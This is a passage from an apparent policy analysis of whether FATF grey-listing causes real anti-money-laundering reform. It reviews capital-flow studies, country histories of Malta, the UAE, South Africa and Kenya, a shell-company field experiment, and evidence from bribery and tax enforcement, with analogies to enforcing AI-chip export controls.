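| Outcome | Best estimate | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong law against financing terrorism | Almost 100% of listed countries after five years, about 25% of unlisted ones (Morse) | Fairly strong, although FATF does not list countries at random |
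| Completion of FATF's action plan | 85 of 112 countries by October 2024 | Weak, because FATF judges the result and there is no comparison group |
| Suspicious-transaction reports and investigations | No causal estimate | Very weak, because some plans reward higher counts |
| Convictions | No causal estimate for listing; in the EU, they rise less than in proportion to reports | Very weak |
| Confiscations and fines | No causal estimate | None |
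| Effectiveness grades | No comparison before and after listing for most countries | None until the current round produces second grades |
| Terrorism | Still increasing three years after listing (Davis) | Weak, because wars and other causes may explain it |
| Lasting improvement after removal | 11 of the 18 countries now listed had left the list before | Suggestive that many reforms fall short, but the standard also changed |

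## Statistical evidence on whether grey-listing costs countries money

Morse's explanation for the new laws depends on banks and investors doing less business with a listed country, or at least being expected to. Economists have looked for this penalty in payments, bank lending and investment, and their estimates range from no effect to a fall in investment that would be large even in a financial crisis.

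### Payments and capital

The most direct evidence comes from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. This is odd, because foreign banks are supposed to worry about dirty money coming out of a listed country. The fall was also more likely in payments from countries with weak controls, although banks in strictly regulated countries have more to fear from their regulators. Listing therefore seems to disrupt payments, but not quite in the way Morse's argument would suggest. The data show the number of payments but not their value. If banks mainly refuse small transfers, whose fees don't cover the cost of extra checks, the money received falls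 by less than 10%.

Kida and Paetzold (2021) report a much larger effect in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. Using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for mostly emerging and developing countries, they estimate that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP around the time of listing. Foreign direct investment (investment in businesses that the investor at least partly controls) fell by 3.0% of GDP. Both figures are shares of quarterly GDP, so 7.6% is about 1.9% of annual GDP for each quarter that the fall lasts.

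Interest rates, commodity prices and credit ratings also affect capital flows, and a researcher can get different answers by controlling for different ones. Kida and Paetzold used a statistical procedure called lasso to select, from 2,842 candidates, the variables that best predicted either capital inflows or listing. This prevented them from picking the controls that gave the most striking result, but it can't correct for something that no variable measures, such as a banking scandal that both alarms investors and attracts FATF's attention.

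Kida and Paetzold's estimate is probably too high. They report that only a quarter of emerging and developing countries had a quarterly fall in inflows larger than this estimate during the global financial crisis. It would be surprising if falls that large regularly followed a mere request that banks consider the risk. The estimate rests on 28 listed countries, and listed quarters make up only about 0.7% of the data. They also found that inflows soon began to recover, and that residents sent less money abroad at the time of listing, which offset part of the loss.

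Lagarda and Verastegui used a similar method on 86 countries, 45 of them listed, and found a fall of 2.3% of quarterly GDP, less than a third as large. They also fitted one trend to the quarters before FATF published a listing and another to the quarters after, and measured the gap between the two at publication. Capital inflows dropped by 1.4% of quarterly GDP and incoming bank payments by about 1.25%. When they repeated the test 500 times with listings randomly assigned to other FATF meeting dates, they found practically no effect. The drop is therefore unlikely to come from something else that tends to happen in FATF's meeting months of February, June and October.

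The paper's results for money leaving the country are less reliable. Capital outflows seem to rise, but the change in bank outflows at publication is given as a fall of about 0.7% of GDP in one part of the paper and a rise of about 0.6% in another. Neither figure is statistically significant.

FATF's lists have also changed over time. *Economic Consequences of FATF Greylisting*, a La Trobe University study by Morris, Howell and de Koker (2021), divides them into three phases and looks for correlations with economic indicators in 173 countries. From 2000 to 2007, FATF named countries without a full assessment and hinted at economic isolation. From 2008 to 2015, it introduced action plans but also listed countries that had refused to commit to one. Since 2016, the grey list has contained only countries that have agreed to a plan. The study finds the clearest negative correlations in the second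 phase. In the third, some correlations are positive, with higher share values and fewer bad loans. Morris and colleagues warn that these correlations don't prove causation, but the difference between phases is a reason to doubt that estimates from before 2016 still apply.

### The case against a penalty

Morse estimated the penalty using cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of lending between banks in different countries. According to Kida and Paetzold, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* reports that these liabilities fell by 15–16% after listing. In a 2024 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, Case-Ruchala and Nance reran this analysis with more countries.

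Morse's model controlled for inflation, debt and other economic conditions. It excluded every country that lacked figures for at least one of these, which left only ten of the 47 listed countries. Case-Ruchala and Nance first removed the controls but kept the same ten countries, and liabilities still fell by about 14%. When they added the other listed countries, the fall shrank to between 2% and 3%, which they could not distinguish from zero. The margin of error on that figure is small enough that a 15% fall in the average listed country is unlikely.

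They also tried a newer method, which compares countries listed at the same time with countries that FATF never listed, and found no significant effect on bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. But the 95% confidence interval for quarterly bank liabilities runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, so the test can't rule out even Morse's original estimate.

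Case-Ruchala and Nance interviewed people who help banks check their customers about why banks might ignore the list. A bank may consult dozens or hundreds of lists, and specialist firms sell it detailed information on individual clients. Knowing that a client is in Kenya adds little if the bank already knows who owns the client's company and where its money comes from. A standard questionnaire from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large global banks, has 107 questions, of which nine mention FATF but none concern FATF's lists.

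The interviews make it hard to believe that large banks cut off a whole country because of a FATF announcement. But a listing can influence banks indirectly. The European Union's list, which binds European banks, has usually followed FATF's. Commercial country-risk ratings also draw on FATF's lists, so a bank may respond to a listing without checking those lists itself.

### Why the estimates differ

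| Study | Data | Countries | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collin and colleagues | Monthly payments, 2004–2014 | All those connected to SWIFT | Payments matched to listing dates | Up to 10% fewer received, no change in number sent |
| Morse | Quarterly bank liabilities, 2010–2015 | 10 listed | Each country followed over time, with economic controls | Fall of 15–16% |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | The same data, later extended to 2000–2020 | 47 listed in the main test | The same without controls, then a comparison with never-listed countries | No significant change |
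| Kida and Paetzold | Quarterly capital inflows, 2000–2017 | 28 listed, 53 unlisted | Controls chosen by lasso | Fall of 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Quarterly capital inflows, mostly 2005–2022 | 45 listed, 41 unlisted | Controls chosen by machine learning, and the jump at publication | Fall of 2.3% on average, 1.4% at publication |
| Morris and colleagues | Annual economic indicators, 2000–2019 | 173 | Correlations in each phase | Clearest negative correlations in 2008–2015, some positive ones later |

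Some of the disagreement comes from the units. If a country's cross-border bank liabilities equal 20% of its annual GDP, a 15% fall in those liabilities is worth 3% of GDP. A reduction in inflows of 2.3% of quarterly GDP is worth about 0.6% of annual GDP, so after five quarters it would also add up to roughly 3%. If the reduction lasted only one quarter, a study using annual data could easily miss it, because ordinary fluctuations are much larger than 0.6% of GDP.

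Lagarda and Verastegui estimate the total annual impact of a listing at 0.65% to 1.1% of GDP, counting both lower inflows and higher outflows. They seem to get this by dividing their quarterly figures by four, which would be right if the effect lasted a single quarter. If it lasted a year, the impact would be about four times as large.

Estimates of the loss also depend on which countries are studied. The ten listed countries with complete data in Morse's model tended to have small bank liabilities. Lagarda and Verastegui find that capital inflows fall by about 2.5% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies, but by only 1.2% in advanced ones. A sample of small, poorer economies may therefore show a real loss that disappears in a broader average. This makes the results harder to apply to chip transit countries, some of which are rich. But Lagarda and Verastegui also find slightly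 larger losses in countries that trade a lot, as transit countries generally do.

Estimates also depend on how a study treats the period before the listing. Suppose that capital inflows are normally 10% of GDP, slip to 9% after a bad evaluation and drop to 7.5% when FATF publishes the listing. The measured loss is 1.5 points if the baseline is the period just after the evaluation, and 2.5 if it is normal times. The extra point could come from investors expecting the listing, or from the same bad government that led to the bad evaluation. Kida and Paetzold count quarters on both sides of the announcement as part of the event, and their estimate of the loss grows from 4.8% of GDP with the narrowest window to 8.2% with the widest. They acknowledge that the wider windows may pick up other causes. Lagarda and Verastegui find little sign of a trend before publication, although inflows fall somewhat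 more at the first public announcement than at the formal listing.

Finally, researchers have combined lists for which FATF asked for very different reactions. Kida and Paetzold's data include FATF's first list, from 2000, and so does the table of listings in Lagarda and Verastegui's paper. That table also includes Iran, now on the black list, though missing data may have kept it out of the estimates. If five severe listings each cut inflows by 20% of GDP and 45 mild ones had no effect, the average cut would be 2% of GDP, which would mislead a country deciding how much to fear the grey list.

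Grey-listing has probably caused a modest fall in the money entering emerging economies, at least in the years around 2010 to 2015. The payments data and the two studies of capital flows all point to a fall, and Lagarda and Verastegui's result at the publication date is hard to explain by general economic weakness. There is much less evidence that today's milder list has the same effect.

### What a fall in inflows costs

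A fall in capital inflows does not reduce a country's income by the same amount, because most of this money is lent or invested for profit and its owners expect it back. For a country with a GDP of $400 billion, a fall equal to 0.65% of GDP is $2.6 billion. If its companies can replace that money by paying two percentage points more in interest, the cost is $52 million a year.

That is less than the $75 million that traders on one smuggling route could earn in the earlier example. A government that shared in those profits might decide to accept the listing, but it would have more reason to avoid it if the country could not replace the lost money. Kida and Paetzold warn that a sudden loss of inflows could drain a vulnerable country's reserves and force it to seek an IMF programme. The same listing could therefore harm a heavily indebted country much more than a rich one.

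Some of the money may also arrive by other routes. Kida and Paetzold found that when countries were listed, the unexplained items in their international accounts, where informal transfers tend to show up, rose slightly, but too little to account for most of the fall. Lagarda and Verastegui add that their data do not cover cryptocurrencies or money-transfer businesses. Using these substitutes reduces the economic penalty, but it also moves money into channels that are harder for the authorities to watch.

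Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that capital inflows fall by 1.4% of quarterly GDP when FATF grey-lists a country and rise by only about 0.9% when FATF removes it. They attribute the difference to the time and expense of rebuilding relationships between banks. Avoiding the list is therefore worth more to a government than getting off it, so the threat of listing may produce more reform than the listing itself. However, their estimate covers only the period close to removal, and the rest of the money may return later.

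### Reform without the harm

Case-Ruchala and Nance call the power of FATF's lists a "rational myth", because officials reform to avoid financial harm for which there is little statistical evidence. Belief in this harm can be difficult to disprove, because a government that reforms in time to avoid listing never finds out what it would have cost. A listed country may have a bad year for other reasons and blame the list. The belief is also useful to people who want reform. Morris and colleagues report that businesses and civil society have invoked economic harm to press governments into reform, and that governments have invoked it to weaken opposition to new laws. Officials who use the belief this way have little reason to commission research that might disprove it.

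A simple calculation suggests how long a false belief could survive if governments did learn from one another. Suppose a finance ministry is 90% sure that listing costs 2% of GDP, and otherwise thinks it costs nothing. Reform costs 0.5% of GDP, so it is worthwhile as long as the ministry remains at least 25% sure of the loss. In fact, listing costs nothing, but ordinary fluctuations with a standard deviation of 5% of GDP make this hard to see. Each harmless listing then reduces the logarithm of the ministry's odds by an average of:

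2² / (2 × 5²) = 0.08

The odds have to fall from 9 to 1 in favour of the loss to 3 to 1 against it, which lowers their natural logarithm by about 3.3. This would take about 41 listings, or about eight years if FATF listed five countries a year. The present system is already twice that old. If the penalty is a myth, governments are learning more slowly than this, perhaps because few study what happened to other listed countries.

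The belief that grey-listing harms a country could fade much faster if a prominent country ignored a listing and visibly prospered. Other governments would then have less reason to reform, and each new listing that did no harm would weaken the threat further. A list for chip enforcement would start without FATF's reputation, so governments would probably judge it by what happened to the first countries on it. Unlike FATF, supplier states could impose a penalty directly by withholding chips.

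### The cost of higher standards

A government also has to consider what reform will cost. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny estimate this from the timing of FATF's evaluations. At the start of each round, FATF sets the order of its evaluations, largely according to when it last evaluated each country, so a country's turn has little to do with the state of its economy at the time. Countries make more than 85% of their improvement in the three years that begin with the evaluation report, so researchers can compare those years with the same years in countries not under evaluation.

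In the four years after an evaluation, trade with other countries fell by 3.7% and foreign direct investment rose by 8.1%. Trade probably fell because stricter checks make payments slower and more expensive. Investors, who commit their money for longer, may care more about whether a country is well regulated. According to another summary of the paper by Fracassi and colleagues, trade fell mainly in goods prone to trade-based laundering, in which criminals move money by misstating what a shipment is worth. Some of the lost trade may therefore have been fraudulent or overvalued, and losing it may have done the country little harm.

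Fracassi and colleagues found that foreign direct investment rose, whereas Kida and Paetzold found that it fell. Both may be right, because Kida and Paetzold measured changes within a few quarters in countries that had done badly enough to be listed, while Fracassi and colleagues measured changes over four years in evaluated countries in general, most of which FATF did not list. Higher standards could attract investors in the long run even if a public warning drives some away at first. Fracassi and colleagues also found that detected cases of money laundering rose, by 31% in one version of the paper and 37% in the other, but they found no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking or fraud. Their estimates cover evaluation and the reforms that go with it, so they do not show what the grey list adds.

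Strict enforcement can also make a given risk more expensive. Stebunovs (2025) finds in *Clean Money, High Costs?* that money-laundering risk raises the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. A bank that expects a fine has to spend money on checks that a bank with a lenient regulator can skip.

These costs could be substantial for a trading hub. If a country trades $300 billion of goods a year, a 3.7% fall is about $11 billion. Most of that is money the country would have paid others for the goods, but if a tenth would have stayed in the country as wages, profits and taxes, the loss is $1.1 billion a year. New foreign investment may make up for this loss, but the gains would probably go to different people. The freight companies and traders who lose business have a clear reason to oppose reform,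 while the workers a future investor would hire don't yet know that they would benefit.

Trade fell less for countries whose rules became more like those of their trading partners. A bank or exporter can then use one set of checks on both sides of the border. This gives a government a reason to wait for its partners before tightening its own rules, much as in the minimum-effort game, because each country loses less trade if they all tighten together. But the benefit comes from having similar rules, and countries could also get it by agreeing on lax ones. An agreement on chip enforcement would therefore have to set a standard that is high as well as common, and it would cost its members least if they already traded heavily with each other.

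## Country histories and field tests of real compliance

Averages across dozens of countries show little of what a government does between joining the grey list and leaving it. Malta, the United Arab Emirates, South Africa and Kenya joined the list between 2021 and 2024, after evaluations that graded both their laws and how well those laws worked in practice. All but Kenya have since left it.

| | Malta | Emirates | South Africa | Kenya |
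|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation adopted | July 2019 | February 2020 | June 2021 | September 2022 |
| Joined the grey list | June 2021 | March 2022 | February 2023 | February 2024 |
| Headings in the action plan | 3 | 7 | 8 | 7 still open in June 2026 |
| Left the list | June 2022 | February 2024 | October 2025 | Still on it |
| Months on the list | 12 | 24 | 32 | 34 so far |
| Months from evaluation to removal | 35 | 48 | 52 | 51 so far |

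### Two financial centres

Malta is a small member of the European Union with large financial and online gambling industries. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's review body, evaluated it in 2019. *Deep Dive* (2022), an analysis by the regulatory data company VIXIO, reports that the assessors found Malta did not treat money-laundering cases as a priority. Balina and colleagues add that the country's financial intelligence unit and its prosecutors coordinated poorly, and that its register of company owners was full of errors.

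Malta's government did much of the reform work before FATF listed the country. By June 2021 it had given the police more resources, adopted a national confiscation policy and passed a law allowing confiscation without a conviction. FATF acknowledged these steps but still listed Malta. One explanation, in The Malta Independent (2021), was that MONEYVAL had looked only at technical compliance, while FATF also looked at whether the rules worked in practice. The action plan required Malta to penalise companies that gave false information about their owners, and the lawyers and accountants who let them. Malta also had to use financial intelligence in tax cases and have its intelligence unit analyse more of them.

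The Maltese regulator's own figures, which VIXIO compiled along with those on reports, show a rise in activity:

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement actions | 52 | 76 |
| Supervisory contacts with firms | about 400 | about 600 |
| Suspicious-activity reports | about 5,000 | 7,218 |
| Intelligence reports | 4,539 | 8,443 |

The regulator imposed about €908,000 in fines in 2021, compared with €1.2 million from 2017 to 2019. That is more than double the earlier annual rate, but still small for a financial centre. FATF listed Malta halfway through 2021, so the threat of listing may explain as much of the rise as the listing itself. These figures do not include convictions. VIXIO also found little discernible damage to Malta's economy, so the government reformed quickly without much economic harm.

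FATF removed Malta from its grey list after a year because the country had become better at detecting false ownership information, punishing negligent gatekeepers and pursuing tax-related money laundering. VIXIO expected the stricter supervision to last, but it made that forecast only two months after the removal.

The Emirates had a longer plan, although they had already dealt with more than half of the evaluation's key recommendations. FATF asked them, among other things, to request more help from foreign investigators, give their financial intelligence unit more resources, bring more money-laundering cases and get better at catching sanctions evaders. A year later, four of the seven items remained, including the one on investigations and prosecutions. FATF had by then accepted the work on sanctions, but that item covered United Nations sanctions, so it did not test how the Emirates enforce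 their own export-control law.

A rich government can build institutions quickly. According to Investment International, the United Arab Emirates set up an executive office against money laundering, created a special court for financial crime and issued new guidelines for banks and other businesses. FATF removed the country from its grey list in February 2024. Two months later the European Parliament blocked a proposal to take it off the EU's high-risk list, and the EU didn't remove it until 2025. The delay shows that politicians elsewhere doubted the reforms, although it doesn't prove that their doubts were justified.

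### South Africa and Kenya

South Africa also fixed its laws first. Its 2021 evaluation found a sound legal framework but serious gaps in how the authorities used it, according to *The Consequences of FATF Greylisting* (Landstedt, 2025). In December 2022 the country enacted two laws, one tightening its rules on money laundering and company ownership and the other tightening its law on terrorism. The National Treasury's *Treasury on listing of South Africa by the Financial Action Task Force* says that the evaluation's 67 recommended actions had shrunk to eight areas of deficiency by the time of listing, all concerning effective implementation.

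Legislation thus took a year and a half, and the rest took almost three more years. The eight areas contained 22 separate actions, and FATF sent a team to check the results in July 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *South Africa*. Among other things, the authorities had to use more financial intelligence, confiscate the proceeds of more kinds of crime, and show a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions of complex money laundering.

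FATF's public statements do not show how large these increases were. When FATF removed South Africa from its grey list in October 2025, it described the eight completed items in almost exactly the words it had used to set them in 2023. The announcement even repeats a slip in the plan, which called for "effective, proportionate, and effective sanctions". The visiting team presumably saw real case files, but FATF told the public only that South Africa had completed the items.

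Landstedt interviewed 12 people, mostly from South African finance, tourism, government and civil society. They generally accepted that weak enforcement had caused the listing, and thought stricter rules burdened charities and small businesses most. The sample is too small to measure anything, but the interviews suggest who might oppose such reforms once the outside pressure ends. South Africa has had little time to relax, because its next evaluation falls in 2026–27.

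Kenya had been through the FATF listing process before. *How weak enforcement hamper's fight against financial crime* (Dianah, 2024) reports the recollections of Habil Olaka, a former head of the Kenya Bankers Association. He said political will appeared when the country faced the black list, which would have cut its banks off from their foreign partners. The government set up a financial intelligence unit and an agency to recover criminal assets, and FATF took Kenya off the list in 2014. Olaka speaks for an industry that wanted those reforms, but the institutions he describes do exist and remained in place after Kenya left the list.

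Ten years later, Kenya was back on the list, despite another package of amendments in 2023. Kenyan firms filed 6,631 suspicious-transaction reports that year, compared with Dianah's figure of 5,100 for all of 2017 to 2022. Banks and mortgage lenders filed 88% of the 2023 reports. The other reporting businesses, including estate agents and casinos, filed fewer than 800.

Results in court lagged far behind. Kenya's national risk assessment found that 19% of fraud-related investigations led to prosecution and the conviction rate was 17%. If the second figure refers to prosecutions, as conviction rates usually do, about 3% of investigations ended in a conviction. More reports would not help much while most cases are lost at these later stages.

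Part of the problem is coordination. Kenya has had a committee for its border agencies since 2014, with joint operations centres at Mombasa's port, Nairobi's main airport and a crossing to Tanzania. Evaluators still rated it non-compliant on national cooperation, as the legal scholar Joy Malala notes in an analysis carried by allAfrica (2026). She describes a similar difficulty at Nigerian airports, where customs officers had the legal power to stop undeclared cash but a separate airports authority controlled some of the equipment for detecting it. The two agencies have since set up joint declaration rooms. Chip enforcement could fail in the same way if customs officers can open a crate but only staff at another ministry can identify its contents.

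Others blame politics. The lawyer Charles Kanjama told Dianah that politicians are often implicated in financial crime themselves, so they look for ways around the laws they pass. Training and equipment would not fix that conflict of interest.

Kenya has made some progress since 2024. In October 2025, FATF wanted it to write a licensing law for cryptocurrency businesses and bring more terrorist-financing cases. Both demands were gone by June 2026, but FATF's *grey list* (2026) still gave seven headings of unfinished work, the same number as before. The government counts smaller steps and says it has completed 13 of 21, according to Njaaga in *Kenya seeks EU support to exit financial crime watchlists*. Kenya was not among the four countries FATF removed from the list in October 2025, and it missed its own target, reported by BusinessDay, of leaving by May 2026.

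### Capacity and the height of the bar

Countries differ less in how long they took to reform than their time on the list suggests. Malta spent only one year on the list, but it was already two years into its reforms when it was listed, so its case does not show that a capable financial centre needs one year and a poor state four or more. Counting from the evaluation, Malta took about three years, the Emirates four and South Africa slightly more than four.

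Poverty also doesn't prevent removal. Nigeria left after 32 months, the same time as South Africa. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is much poorer than Kenya, left after four years. Kenya's delay must have other causes too, such as the political resistance Kanjama describes.

However, these countries did not all have to meet the same requirements. FATF asked Malta to use financial intelligence against tax evaders. The Congo's plan included finishing a risk assessment, naming supervisors for businesses that had none, and giving its financial intelligence unit adequate resources. Each plan corrects the faults of one country, which is sensible if the aim is for each country to improve on where it started. But this means that countries removed from the list do not necessarily meet a common minimum standard. A smuggler choosing among transit countries would care about how strong enforcement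 actually is in each, and a country that had completed an easy plan could still be his best option.

### Posing as a customer

All the evidence so far comes from governments or from assessors who rely largely on government records. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman instead tested firms directly. *Global Shell Games* (2014) describes how they posed as customers and asked firms around the world to set up companies for them. Under FATF's standards, these firms should establish who a customer really is, because a company with an untraceable owner can be used to hide bribes, launder money or buy restricted goods.

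The researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries. Each email came from an invented business consultant who wanted a company and as much confidentiality as possible. At random, they varied who the consultant was and what he wrote:

- in the baseline version, he came from a small rich country with little corruption, such as Norway;
- in the corruption version, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement;
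- in the terrorism version, he came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia;
- other versions mentioned FATF's rules or the legal penalties for breaking them, or offered extra money to avoid the paperwork.

They then sorted the replies and counted a firm as fully compliant if it asked for certified identity documents. About 48% of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity document.

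The more surprising result was where these firms were. The researchers calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, to be offered an untraceable company, which is 1/p if a share p of approaches succeeds.

| Location of the firms | Approaches needed | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | about 25 | 4% |
| Developing countries | about 12 | 8% |
| Rich countries | about 8 | 13% |

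Firms in places such as the Cayman Islands were much stricter than those in the United States or Britain. Only ten of 1,722 American firms asked for certified documents, although many of the others didn't reply. Excluding law firms, an untraceable company was easier to get in the United States than anywhere except Kenya. Sharman had already found the same pattern in a much smaller test, in which 13 of the 17 firms that agreed to form an anonymous company were in rich countries.

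Mentioning FATF's rules made firms no more likely to follow them, and offering a premium to avoid the rules made firms markedly less careful. Firms were more wary of the supposed terrorist financier but otherwise responded remarkably little to obvious signs of risk. The same three researchers later extended the method to banks in *Banking Bad?* and again found that a customer's apparent risk made little difference to how firms treated him.

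The usual explanation for the havens' strictness is that outside pressure since about 2000 had led them to license and inspect the firms that form companies. Most American states did not ask who owned a company, so many of the American firms were obeying their own law. If this explanation is right, the experiment is some of the best evidence that outside pressure can change what businesses do as well as what statutes require. But the pressure was not randomly assigned, and havens differ from the United States in other ways. For example, havens have a few specialised firms whose business depends on their licence, while American firms sell cheap companies in bulk.

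The experiment also measures only the first step of compliance, because a firm that asks for a passport by email may still accept a forged one or never check whether the person named is the real owner. Even so, a country cannot improve its result by hiring a better official to fill in the assessors' questionnaire. An inspector could use the same approach on companies that resell AI servers.

### Reforms aimed at the assessors

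Cosmetic compliance is reform designed to satisfy assessors without doing much about the crime. Balina and colleagues cite Sharman's argument that outside pressure pushes developing countries to adopt rules that exceed their capacity, which officials then enforce weakly or erratically. A Kenyan participant in the debate described the same problem in The Standard's *Kenya faces new dirty cash scrutiny as peers exit list*, saying, "We have amazing frameworks and policies, but actual implementation is normally hampered."

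FATF has responded mainly by grading countries on effectiveness, and the four histories suggest that this removed the easiest way to avoid listing, which was to pass laws. Many countries had done so under the old test, but Malta and South Africa could not. FATF's own 2022 review of its system found that about 52% of countries had the laws they needed to find out who owned a company, but only 9% were effective at preventing the misuse of companies. FATF also tightened its ownership standard that year, requiring countries to keep the information in a register or have an equally efficient alternative.

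Countries can fake effectiveness too, though this is harder. Many items in the action plans require an increase without setting a level. A country can triple its prosecutions from two a year to six and still ignore nearly all the laundering within its borders. FATF tries to prevent this by requiring that cases match the country's main risks, and by sending a team to confirm that reforms will last. Outsiders cannot easily check FATF's judgement because it does not publish the case figures with its decision.

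The distinction between cosmetic and real reform is also not always sharp, because an institution created to satisfy assessors can become useful later if a government wants to use it. Kenya's financial intelligence unit may have begun as a way to escape the black list, but it now receives thousands of reports a year.

### Powerful states

The shell-company experiment raises an awkward question about which countries FATF puts on its grey list. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest grade both for preventing the misuse of companies and for the corresponding rules, but the country came nowhere near the grey list because it did well on most other outcomes. FATF's thresholds give every outcome the same weight, so a failure in the world's largest market for companies counts no more than the same failure in Malta.

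Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the US grade on ownership rules in 2024. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from this requirement. A small state that earned a better grade by passing a law and then stopped applying it to domestic companies would probably expect FATF's reviewers to follow up.

Politics can also affect listings because FATF decides by consensus. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but has not listed it despite repeated Ukrainian requests. In 2021, India's foreign minister boasted that his government had kept Pakistan on the list. Pakistan had by then completed 26 of the 27 items in its first plan, and it received a second plan that June. FATF said the new plan addressed faults found in a separate 2019 evaluation, and its published record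 supports this. Still, the minister's remark made it easier for Pakistanis to believe that FATF had raised its requirements for political reasons.

African governments have a similar complaint. Sub-Saharan countries made up 12 of the 21 on the grey list after February 2024, according to The Standard, and the chairman of Kenya's tax authority objected that FATF judges the country by a Eurocentric standard. FATF now gives priority to its own members and to rich countries, which partly addresses this complaint. It has also listed some larger states with allies, including Turkey, the Emirates and South Africa.

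Unequal treatment is unfair, and it also weakens the controls. If the rules exempt a major market, criminals can use that market, however strict small states become. A government under review also has an excuse for doing the minimum if its reviewers ignore the same faults at home. Supplier states that wanted to grade Malaysia on how it vets buyers of AI servers would have to let Malaysian officials examine how American resellers vet theirs.

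## Evidence from bribery, tax, aviation and earlier export controls

A powerful state can pressure another country without grading it, by prosecuting that country's companies. The United States has done this for years in foreign bribery cases, alongside a peer review system much like FATF's. Tax havens, airlines and earlier export controls are three more tests of outside pressure, and some of them let researchers measure things that studies of FATF cannot.

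### Prosecuting other countries' companies

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. Other governments had little reason to follow, because companies that could still pay bribes had an advantage over their American rivals. In 1997 the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, agreed on a convention requiring them all to ban such bribes. It now has 46 parties, according to Law360's *Foreign Countries Have Strong Foundation To Fill FCPA Void* (2025).

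The convention's Working Group on Bribery reviews each member in phases, first its law and later how it enforces it. Officials from two other members lead the review and visit the country. The group then adopts and publishes a report, which the country under review cannot veto. The group has no grey list, but if a government ignores the recommendations, it can send a mission to that government's ministers or criticise the government publicly.

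Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, tested whether American prosecutions lead other countries to enforce their own bribery laws. They followed countries over time and compared those whose companies US prosecutors had pursued with those whose companies they had not. The odds of a country bringing its first case were twenty times greater if US prosecutors had pursued its companies, according to a passage from the paper quoted by Farrell (2012) in *The International Consequences of US Anti-Bribery Law*.

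Odds exaggerate the change in probability. If a country has a 5% chance of bringing its first case, its odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by twenty gives 20 to 19, or a 51% chance, so the probability rises about tenfold, which is still a very large effect.

Some of it probably reflects which cases American prosecutors can win. They need foreign bank records and witnesses, and Law360 reports that agencies from 62 countries helped with successful US cases over the previous decade. A government willing to help is presumably also more likely to bring its own case. Lorenzo Crippa, a political scientist, finds that US authorities are more likely to prosecute foreign companies with investments in the United States, because these companies have a reputation there to protect and therefore cooperate. This selection is less of a problem, since it depends more on the company than on its government.

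A first case is also only a modest test of whether a country enforces its bribery laws. The prosecutor may get most of the evidence from American investigators pursuing the same company, and the government may never look for bribery again.

It is hard to tell whether peer review or American prosecution led Britain to reform its bribery law. In December 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, its largest defence company. The Working Group condemned the state of British law in 2008, and warned that business partners and development banks might have to check British companies more closely. In March 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in an American court and was fined $400 million. Parliament passed a new Bribery Act the following month. Either the review or the prosecution might explain the Act, but Britain's own Law Commission had also been recommending reform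 since 1998.

International agreement and American enforcement may work best together. Brewster (2020) argues that the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention was decisive for American enforcement because it made the ban on bribery a binding international principle, which gave prosecutors a legitimate reason to pursue foreign companies as well as American ones. When she wrote, foreign companies had received seven of the ten largest penalties under the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. A shared standard for chip enforcement might similarly make it easier for Malaysia to accept an American case against a Malaysian reseller.

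However, the bribery cases mostly involved large multinationals, which cannot easily disappear. A shell company that buys 500 servers and then dissolves has no reputation to protect. Prosecution would probably have more effect on server makers, big distributors and data centre operators, which could then refuse to deal with shell companies.

Prosecution also depends on one government's priorities. *FCPA Enforcement* (Stobwasser, Bleazard and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 report for the French government that accused the United States of using the FCPA as a weapon against European companies, and a February 2025 executive order by President Trump that took the opposite view. The order paused new FCPA investigations, which the Justice Department resumed that June under narrower guidelines. Other countries could fill the gap, as Law360 suggests, but Kaczmarek and Newman's result implies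 that many of them started enforcing only after an American case.

### Where the hidden money went

The best measurements of displacement come from tax evasion, because banks report how much money the residents of each country hold with them. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to share bank information. The OECD named 42 havens that fell short, and all of them committed to the target within five days. By the end of the year, havens had signed more than 300 treaties.

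*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) uses confidential quarterly figures from 2003 to 2011 on the deposits that each country's residents held in 13 tax havens. It compares pairs of countries that signed a treaty, such as France and Switzerland, with pairs that did not. A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11%. If tax evaders owned half of the deposits, the paper's working assumption, they withdrew about 22% of their money and left the rest in place.

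The money that left mainly went to other havens that had no treaty with the depositor's country. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard and lost 15% of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60%.

Johannesen and Zucman's estimates suggest that roughly four-fifths of the money that leaves a haven after it signs a treaty moves to other havens. Suppose French residents keep €100 million offshore, €10 million of it in a haven that signs a treaty with France. That haven loses about €1.4 million, and French deposits in the other havens rise by about 1.2%, or €1.1 million. The estimate of that rise is imprecise, but it is consistent with the finding that total offshore deposits did not fall. Most of the movement began about six months after a treaty was signed.

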